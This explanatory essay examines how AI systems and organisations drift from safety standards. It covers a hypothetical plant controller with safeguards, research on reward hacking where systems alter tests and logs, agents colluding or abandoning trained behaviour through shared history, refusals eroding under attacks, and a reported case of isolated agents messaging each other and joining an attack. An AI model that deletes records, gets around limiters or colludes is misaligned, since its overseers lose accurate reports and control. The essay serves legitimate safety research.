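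The full model also allows for features that agents learn faster or confuse with each other. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A modeller could treat the ten numbers as ten stocks, with each retraining as a flow into them. Retrained software at the plant might therefore keep some of what it learned under an old policy, instead of just pursuing the new reward.

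But to predict the agents' goals, Brown and Young needed more than training records. They had to measure what many agents did outside their training conditions to fit the 57 settings that the agents shared. They also knew which features could matter, because they had designed every object. A plant's developers would have to train many versions of the software, test each in unfamiliar conditions, and guess the relevant features. The predictions were also imperfect, and a version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well. All the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, so it is unclear whether a few numbers would be enough for a language model.

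State variables therefore seem adequate for a reward that people retrain, if the modeller can measure how those people's standards change. For a learned goal, state variables are adequate once somebody has measured the software's behaviour under conditions like those the plant will drift into. Without such measurements the equations will still run, but the goal in them will be the modeller's assumption.

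### Running a range of candidates

A modeller who can't identify the goal can list several candidates and simulate each. At the invented plant, she might consider software that only partly follows the record. If half of its concern for harm depends on the record, then at q = 0.7 it runs the pumps at 0.735, which is still safe. It crosses the boundary only if that share is above about 73%. She therefore doesn't need to know the exact share. A trial that put it below 50% would be enough to show that the software stays within the boundary with this amount of missing data.

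Simulating drift and learned goals together can also reveal dangers that neither produces alone. If the plant records 85% of harm, software whose objective counts only recorded harm runs the pumps at 0.735 under the original standard. After two slips in the supervisors' standard, with the same gap in the records, it runs them at 0.815. The two slips alone would have brought the rate only to 0.693.

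A range of scenarios is most useful for comparing safeguards. The plant might keep the supervisors' standard fixed by using old schedules as references, send independent inspectors to complete the records, or fit a limiter that caps pump intensity at 0.75. The table shows the intensity after five retrainings if the plant's own staff record 70% of harm.

| Software's objective | No safeguard | Fixed standard | Complete records | Limiter |
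|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, counts all harm | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Retrained reward, counts all harm | 0.808 | 0.625 | 0.808 | 0.750 |
| Fixed reward, counts recorded harm | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Retrained reward, counts recorded harm | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.808 | 0.750 |

Used alone, the fixed standard and the complete records each leave the plant over the boundary in two of the four cases. Together, they keep it at 0.625 in all four. The limiter works alone in every case, but someone has to set it below a boundary whose position nobody knows. The modeller can draw these conclusions without deciding which row describes the real software, as long as she includes a row that resembles it.

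A small published experiment works along these lines. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests language models trained to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier evidence. The researchers placed each model in a loop where simulated people passed on its reports, and more trust led to more repetition. The equation for trust could come from a system dynamics model:

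new trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × the model's confidence.

They ran the loop from a low starting trust of 0.2 and a high one of 0.8. If the model's confidence is 0.9, for example, one round raises trust from 0.2 to 0.48, or from 0.8 to 0.84. The safeguard reduced errors and drift for every model they tested, with average reductions between 65% and 91%. They tested only two starting values over three rounds, and they varied the people's trust rather than the model's goal. But the experiment shows that a trained component and a hand-written feedback equation can run together, and that researchers can use them to test a safeguard.

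### Actions the model leaves out

A more fundamental objection is that a capable system may do things the model has no variable for. The software at the invented plant can only choose an intensity, but real software might also edit the maintenance log. If its objective counts only recorded harm, it can then do better by deleting records than by responding to gaps that other people leave in them. With no harm on record, it would run the pumps at full capacity. The simulation would never show this, because it treats q as something the software cannot change.

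Systems that take actions on computers have many such channels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases of reward hacking by what the system exploits. The simplest are stylistic, such as writing long answers because judges tend to prefer them. At the other end of the scale, a system changes the tests, logs or tools that people use to check it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages and taken part in an attack on an outside company's systems.

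The modeller can add a channel once she has thought of it, for instance by letting the software choose q as well as x. But adding the channels she knows about doesn't show that the list is complete. The possibility of a missing channel is a stronger objection to using the simulation as a forecast than uncertainty about the goal, because she can explore an uncertain goal by varying a number but can't vary an action that is missing from the model.

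How serious this is depends on what the software can do. If it only sends a number to a controller, and engineers have checked that it can do nothing else, the list of actions may be nearly complete. It will not be complete for an agent that can write programs, use the internet and send messages to staff.

Despite this objection, scenario ranges can test safeguards, but a failure in the simulation is more informative than a success. If the software gets past a safeguard when it can only change the pump intensity, the safeguard is unlikely to work when the software also has access to the logs and the internet. The modeller can reject that safeguard, or add another, without listing every action the software could take. When a safeguard succeeds, she has shown only that it works against the actions she included.

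The modeller can also ask what each success depends on. The limiter kept the pumps at 0.75 in the table because the simulation assumed that its sensor was accurate. If the sensor reads 10% too low, the limiter allows an actual intensity of 0.833, which is over the boundary. She can simulate this fault without knowing how the software might cause it, and then ask the plant's engineers whether the software has any connection to the sensor or to the people who calibrate it.

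## What have simulations with drifting AI agents found?

The software at the invented plant changed its behaviour because developers retrained it. An agent built on a language model can also change without retraining, because its behaviour depends on the text it is given. If that text includes a log of what the agent tried earlier and how well it worked, the agent can pick up new habits while its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same. Developers could undo these habits by deleting the log, but to undo a change in the weights they have to retrain the model or go back to an older copy.

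### Five easy problems

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether language models keep the behaviour that training gave them as they gain experience. In the mechanism they call self-interested exploration, an agent chooses between following a rule and breaking it, sees the reward, and adds both to its history. Each round r has three steps:

d_r ~ M(P_r)

R_r = Env(d_r)

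H_r = H_{r−1} ∪ {(d_r, R_r)}.

The model M receives a prompt P_r, which contains the task and the history H so far, and makes a decision d_r. The environment returns a reward R_r, and the history grows by one entry. M has no subscript because nothing retrains it, and in system dynamics terms the history is the only stock.

In the experiment, agents solved maths problems either by writing Python code, which cost 0.7 units, or by reasoning without it, which cost 0.2. A right answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. An agent that can solve an easy problem either way therefore earns a net 1.0 without code and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, using code increases expected net earnings if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points.

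Before the runs, Han and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to use code. They trained one with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, and the other with GRPO, which compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those with the highest reward. Each model then solved up to five easy problems, reviewing its past rewards along the way, before attempting a hard one. The table shows the results on the 157 hard problems.

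| Model | Used code, no easy problems first | Used code, after five | Right answers, no easy problems first | Right answers, after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Five easy problems cut the use of code by more than half in both trained copies. The models had correctly learned that code is a waste on simple sums, but they applied that lesson to problems where code was useful. A ground crew makes a similar mistake if it stops checking for loose objects after finding several aircraft stands clear.

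The results on accuracy are less clear. GPT-4.1-mini did worst after two easy problems, not five. Both trained copies ended up less accurate than the untrained one, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that strong alignment training can make the collapse worse. But the difference is two problems out of 157 for one copy and eight for the other, so it could easily be chance.

There is also some doubt about what reward the agents expected. The appendix's sample prompt for a hard problem offers 1.2 for a right answer instead of 5. If the agents saw that figure, code had to raise their chance of success by 42 percentage points to offset the reward they lost by using it, and giving up code may have been the best way to follow their instruction to maximise reward.

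### When the others are doing it

The paper's other mechanism is imitation. The agents share one history, so each can see what all the others did and earned. In workplace models, habits spread between simulated colleagues in much the same way, but here the modellers did not write the rule for imitation.

Over three rounds, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided simultaneously whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. Otherwise it fell by 20%, and the other copies kept what they had. Han and colleagues had trained some copies not to collude. When success required four colluders, the model without this training initially colluded in 76.8% of decisions, compared with 57.1% for the copy trained with DPO and 35.7% for the one trained with GRPO.

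The protection wore off when collusion was easy. With a threshold of two or four, early successes encouraged more agents to join. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, and some cited the earlier success in their reasoning. With a threshold of six or eight, early attempts usually failed and the collusion rate dropped, often almost to zero. As in the overload model, this reinforcing loop can run in either direction. The size of the prize mattered less, except in borderline cases.

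The behaviour that spread was more innocent than the word "collusion" suggests. Each participant is prompted to maximise its final capital and decides whether to invest $1 million in a shared pool, and nobody loses money if enough of them invest. The experiment shows that shared experience can override a preference instilled by training, but not that the agents would abandon a preference against something harmful as readily.

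Training held up better when eight agents bargained over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit. Some agents had to argue for a higher limit and the others for a lower one. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent's proposal failed to move in its assigned direction. Over six rounds, violations became more common for the untrained Qwen model and for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed low for the DPO-trained copy. The DPO result weakens the paper's general conclusion that current alignment methods offer little protection. Agents in the minority conceded more often, although many people would call that compromise in a real dispute about noise.

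None of these experiments changes any weights during the run. They are closer to a new employee reading the office logbook than to retraining.

### Must safety decay in a closed system?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents cannot simultaneously keep improving itself, stay cut off from human feedback and remain safe. They take many of their examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

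They imagine an ideal distribution π* that gives every possible output the probability it should have by human standards of safety. P_t is the distribution of what the agents actually produce in round t. The distance between the two is

D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / P_t(z)],

where the sum runs over all outputs z. In each round, the agents generate data from P_t and train only on that data. Wang and colleagues write Θ_t for the weights of all the agents, and derive

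I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t).

I stands for mutual information, which here measures the information the weights contain about the ideal. The inequality is like the limit on a photocopy of a photocopy, which cannot recover detail that the first copy lost. It allows the two sides to be equal, so it rules out improvement but doesn't prove that anything gets worse.

The decay comes from sampling. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a refusal of some rare, dangerous request, and the agents train on 1,000 of their own outputs each round. The chance that a round's training data contain no such refusal is 37%. If these refusals become half as common, the chance rises to 61%. Wang and colleagues assume that training makes a behaviour rarer on average when the data contain nothing similar. Under this assumption, a reinforcing loop tends to eliminate rare safe behaviour.

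This is plausible and would matter at a plant where emergencies are rare. But it depends on the assumption about training, and on the agents reaching a stage where some safe behaviour is already very rare. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call a safe, isolated, self-improving society "impossible", but their formal result is only that isolated systems "typically" move towards degradation.

Their measure of safety can also rate a harmless system as less safe than a dangerous one. Suppose the ideal splits its outputs equally between two harmless answers. A system that gives one of them 99% of the time and the other 1% is at a distance of 1.61 from the ideal, although it never produces anything dangerous. A system that produces something dangerous 10% of the time and splits the rest equally between the two harmless answers is at a distance of only 0.11. Growing distance can therefore mean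 that the agents have become more repetitive rather than more dangerous.

#### Twenty rounds of self-improvement

Wang and colleagues also ran two small systems for 20 rounds, both based on Qwen3-8B. In one, an agent wrote questions, another answered them, and reinforcement learning updated the weights of both during the run, so this system involved retraining. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a shared memory, which changed only the text they saw later.

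After each round, the researchers sent the agents 50 harmful requests, using a method designed to get past refusals, and asked them 817 factual questions on which people often hold false beliefs. In the retrained system, the attacks succeeded more and more often, and the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its factual answers also became less accurate. The system with a shared memory became vulnerable to attack more slowly, but its accuracy fell faster, perhaps because the summaries passed errors from one agent to the next.

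These measurements fit the theory but are a weak test of it. The theory describes agents that learn to imitate their own outputs, but one system learned from rewards and the other didn't train at all. There was also no comparison system that received outside feedback. Safety might have declined just as much in such a system, since any further training can disturb what a model learned earlier. A starting score of 3.6 also means the attacks were already working before the agents had evolved much.

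The evidence from Moltbook consists of selected threads. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others said they had joined and began writing doctrine. Wang and colleagues present this as a shared hallucination, but it could equally be role-play, and they don't report how common such threads are.

#### What outside feedback would change

In the theory, feedback from people brings in new information about π*, so the inequality no longer applies. Wang and colleagues suggest putting a checker between the agents' conversations and their next round of training. Fixed rules would take little effort to apply but would miss new kinds of harm, while human reviewers would catch more but work slowly. They also suggest mixing in real-world data and pruning the agents' memory. They tested none of these remedies, so it is unclear how much feedback would be enough. Feedback would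 also help only to the extent that the reviewers' standards held steady, and the supervisors' standards at the invented plant drifted.

Another of their proposals is to compare the agents regularly with the original model and roll back any that have drifted too far from it. This needs no new outside information. It works for the same reason as asking supervisors to judge the same ten old schedules before every retraining, and it suggests that a closed system could preserve much of its original safety by keeping a fixed copy of the original model for comparison. The system would improve more slowly, because some of the changes it rolled back would have been useful.

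### Two meanings of "safety drift"

Safety drift, as Wang and colleagues use the term, can happen within a single conversation. An agent at first refuses to discuss a dangerous plan, but as the conversation grows longer, the new text outweighs its instructions and it joins in. On Moltbook, they saw agents justify taking part in a thread about destroying civilisation as "academic exploration".

Safety drift in an organisation outlasts any one task. If an agent stops refusing a request after fifty messages, starting a new conversation may be enough to make it refuse again. A new mechanic at Alaska Airlines would not have restored the old greasing interval, because the new interval was part of the maintenance programme. "Safety drift" can therefore describe problems with very different remedies, and measuring how quickly an agent stops refusing provides little evidence about how quickly an organisation's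 standards slip.

The two kinds of drift can still contribute to each other. If an agent's refusals often fade late in long tasks and nothing bad follows, its supervisors may stop treating this as a fault, which would be drift in the organisational sense.

### A tutor that underestimates its pupils

The simulation most like a traditional drift model comes from *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 10,000 simulated learners each work through 100 exercises with an automated tutor, which estimates each learner's ability and picks exercises to match. A fifth of the learners write non-standard English, for instance because English is their second language, and the tutor sometimes marks their correct answers wrong. The two groups otherwise start out the same.

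Ability and difficulty both run from 0 to 1. With θ for a learner's ability and β for the difficulty of the exercise,

new θ = θ + α exp(−(θ − β)² / 2ω²) − λ θ.

Here α is the learning rate, which averages 0.02, and λ is a forgetting rate of 0.002. The width ω, set to 0.12, determines how quickly learning falls off when an exercise is too easy or too hard.

The tutor normally sets exercises at its estimate of the learner's ability and expects half the answers to be right. In the simpler of two versions, each right answer raises the estimate by about 0.1 and each wrong one lowers it by the same amount. If the tutor marks 5% of a learner's correct answers wrong, right and wrong marks balance only when the exercises are about 0.15 too easy. The learner then gains less than half as much from each exercise. Because she does well on the easy exercises, her results give the tutor no sign that it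 has underestimated her.

Kamalov and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which learners gain nothing from exercises more than 0.12 away from their ability. Because of this cutoff, the model has a tipping point at an error rate of about 4%. Below that rate, the affected learners get easier work but still make progress, while above it they stop learning and slowly forget. The full simulation has no such jump, because learning declines gradually as exercises get further from the learner's ability, although the harm does grow faster at higher error rates.

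The table shows how far the affected group had fallen behind after 100 exercises. The middle column is for a version that uses a neural network instead of the simple estimate, and the last column is for the simple version with a remedy added.

| Correct answers marked wrong | Gap with simple estimate | Gap with neural network | Gap with simple estimate and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.037 | −0.003 | 0.002 |
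| 10% | 0.089 | −0.001 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 20% | 0.206 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| 30% | 0.306 | 0.086 | 0.089 |

At a 5% error rate, the neural network still underestimates the affected learners and gives them easier work, but they end up no worse off. Kamalov and colleagues attribute this to its better estimates, which keep the exercises within a useful range. A deployed tutor could therefore have the loop they describe without doing measurable harm.

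Other tests changed the gap less. At a 5% error rate, it stayed between 0.022 and 0.042 across different starting abilities for the learners, and between 0.031 and 0.044 when the tutor began by overestimating or underestimating everyone. Errors that came in bursts, or mostly on difficult exercises, had about the same effect as evenly spread ones. When learners could still learn from badly matched exercises at a quarter of the normal rate, the gap shrank to 0.008, but the tutor still estimated the affected learners' ability at 0.64 when it was actually 0.97.

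Under the remedy, the tutor gives a slightly harder exercise to any learner whose estimate has stayed well below the typical one for five exercises in a row. If the learner passes, the tutor raises its estimate to that level without further proof. Occasional random exercises helped much less, reducing the gap at 5% only from 0.038 to 0.035. The remedy depends on comparing learners with each other, so it would work less well if the tutor underestimated nearly everyone.

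The 5% error rate comes from a test of three language models, which marked 40 correct answers written in both standard and second-language English. One model rejected two of the second-language versions, and the others rejected none. Kamalov and colleagues present this as a pilot measurement and state that nobody has yet shown that real students respond to difficulty as the simulated ones do.

The tutor's weights never change during the run. The simple version updates one number per learner by a written formula, and the researchers trained the neural network beforehand. A system dynamics modeller could approximate an average learner with two stocks, true ability and estimated ability.

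### Drift at AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas about drift to the companies that build AI. It takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Vaughan found that engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's O-ring seals on earlier flights, and that each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. This could happen without anyone breaking the rules or knowingly risking lives.

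Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in the Challenger accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes:

- pressure to produce, which shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait
- reassurance from past success
- divisions within the organisation that keep warnings from the people who could act on them
- regulators who gradually come to rely on the companies they oversee.

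They argue that all four now operate at AI developers. For example, when a company releases a model and nothing goes wrong, people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests were sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time. This is the complacency loop from Leveson's NASA models, with AI releases in place of launches.

Barkett and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual, and it contains no simulation. Their cases, like Rasmussen's, all ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often the mechanisms lead to disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers pay more attention to these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and that researchers resigning over safety, or companies rewriting their policies, could be signs that an organisation is learning.

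To tell learning from drift, they propose studying successive versions of developers' safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if standards are eroding. The test would be useful to modellers, who need to measure how fast standards slip. It may be hard to apply because a rival's release of a more capable model is both a competitive threat and new information about what such models can do.

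Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on many of the same disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a common score for how well a model separates one category from another. Like Dobbe, they argue that a good component, even a successfully aligned one, does not make the whole system safe. They mention drift towards failure in connection with maintenance, which for them means both keeping machines working and continuing to follow procedures that seem unnecessary. They argue that both are undervalued.

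One of their examples is software that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though the developers had been concerned about bias. An organisation could have reviewed this software carefully and still missed the problem, because the fault lay in what the software was trained to predict. The example supports looking at the whole system, but it also shows why a model of that system needs to include the software's objective.

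### The missing joint model

None of the three simulations includes an organisation like those in the NASA models. Han's agents have no managers or deadlines, and the payoffs don't change when the agents drift. Wang's agents have no budget and no customers who might complain. Kamalov's tutor isn't part of a school, and the error rate stays the same for all 100 exercises.

A joint model would retrain software inside a changing organisation. Years without an accident would lower supervisors' standards and increase pressure to produce. Developers would retrain the software under those standards, and its new behaviour would affect how many incidents supervisors saw next. The invented plant has this structure, but it uses a formula in place of training. In the beer game, a real network learned inside a model with stocks and delays, but its reward was fixed and its training ended before the test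 games. Wang's system is actually retrained during the run, but the model includes nothing around it that could drift.

Such a model may already exist, perhaps in research on multi-agent reinforcement learning or on hybrid simulations that combine system dynamics with agents. If it doesn't, computing time could be one reason, because training even one network per run is slow, and a joint model would need retraining many times in each run.
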